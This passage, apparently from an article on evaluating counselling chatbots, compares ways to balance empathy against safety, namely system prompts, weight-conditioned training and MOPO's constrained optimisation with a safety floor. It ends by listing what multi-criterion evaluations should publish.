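**Writing a system prompt** takes the least work, because it only means writing standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. In the motivational interviewing experiment, one added sentence raised attunement more than training did. The service would still need to test the prompted model as carefully as a new one, because instructions that work on most posts may fail in a crisis.

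A developer can also train a model to respond to weights for each criterion in its prompt. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, trained a single model this way and report that it beat existing methods on two benchmarks. Unlike a plain prompt, this approach requires special training. Somebody must also choose the weights each time, and a counselling service would have to stop users from lowering the weight on safety.

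**Training with a floor.** A developer can build the floor into training. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, call their method MOPO and presented it at a major machine learning conference in 2026. With empathy as the main criterion and safety as the secondary one, MOPO looks for the model $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; P_e(\pi \succ \mu) - \tau\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_s(\pi \succ \mu) \ge b$$

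Here $P_e(\pi \succ \mu)$ is the chance that the model's answer beats one from a comparison model $\mu$ on empathy, $P_s$ is the same for safety, and $b$ is the safety floor. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. During training, the weight on safety rises when the model is below the floor and falls when it is above. The developer therefore chooses the floor, and training determines the weight. With MODPO, the developer chooses the weight and learns how safe the model is only after training.

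Maximizing one criterion while setting a minimum for the other can reach compromises that weighted averages miss, like the imaginary model with 85% and 54%. Agnihotri and colleagues tested both approaches on a toy problem with a known Pareto front. Training on weighted mixtures of two rewards missed large parts of the front, while maximizing one reward with a minimum on the other came close to it.

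A counselling service still needs a limit on how often the model's answers fail. MOPO's floor only limits how often they lose to the comparison model's answers on average, so good answers to easy posts can offset bad answers in a crisis.

MOPO also regularly resets the floor to a fixed fraction of the level the model recently reached, because developers seldom know in advance what value is achievable. If the fraction were 90% and the model fell to its floor before each reset, ten resets would lower the floor to about 35% of its starting value. The published scores show no sign of such a collapse, but the schedule doesn't rule it out.

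Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on helpfulness and harmlessness, using the same Mistral model that the counselling study started from. Over five runs, one version of MOPO averaged normalized scores of 0.45 and 0.47, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 for MODPO. PARM, a competing method, did slightly better than MOPO, with 0.48 and 0.47. All these scores came from reward models, and nobody has tried MOPO on a counselling model judged by clinicians.

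Retraining takes the most resources of the three alternatives. It requires preference data for every criterion and access to the model's parameters, which rules it out for many commercial models. Beikzadeh and colleagues could train a MOPO version with the data they already have, but they would then have to compare it with the other models and check it for failures in a crisis.

### What an evaluation should publish

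The service could work through this decision only because the paper gives separate averages for empathy and safety. An evaluation that published one combined score would have made the choice on the service's behalf. For readers to choose for themselves, it should include:

- the head-to-head win rate for every pair of models on each criterion, with the number of ties and a confidence interval, so that readers can leave out models they would never use and recalculate the averages
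- the rate of each serious failure, with the number of cases behind it and a definition that clinicians can apply
- the weights at which the recommended model changes, if the evaluation recommends one
- the models' answers and the judge's instructions, so that another team can repeat the comparison with a different judge
- results for different groups of users, where there are enough of them

Evaluators should also report how easily the ranking changes. The free software package *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024) tests whether irrelevant changes, such as adding weak models, alter a benchmark's ranking. In a study with seven models, the researchers could simply remove each model in turn and recalculate the ranking.

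Evaluators can't always report every test in a large benchmark. BIG-bench has more than 200 tests, and its "Lite" edition has 24. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check that such a selection is representative. For example, if a model ranks first on 23 of 100 criteria, a selection made with the method's "group size" set to 10 must include at least two of those 23. The same applies to every other place in the ranking, so a model that does well on many criteria can't look weak just because of which ones the evaluators kept.

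This protects models that do well on many criteria, but a model that ranks first only on safety could lose the one result in its favor. Procaccia and colleagues also offer a version that lets evaluators name groups of criteria the selection must represent. For a counselling model, safety should be one of these groups, even if another model ranks first on every other criterion.
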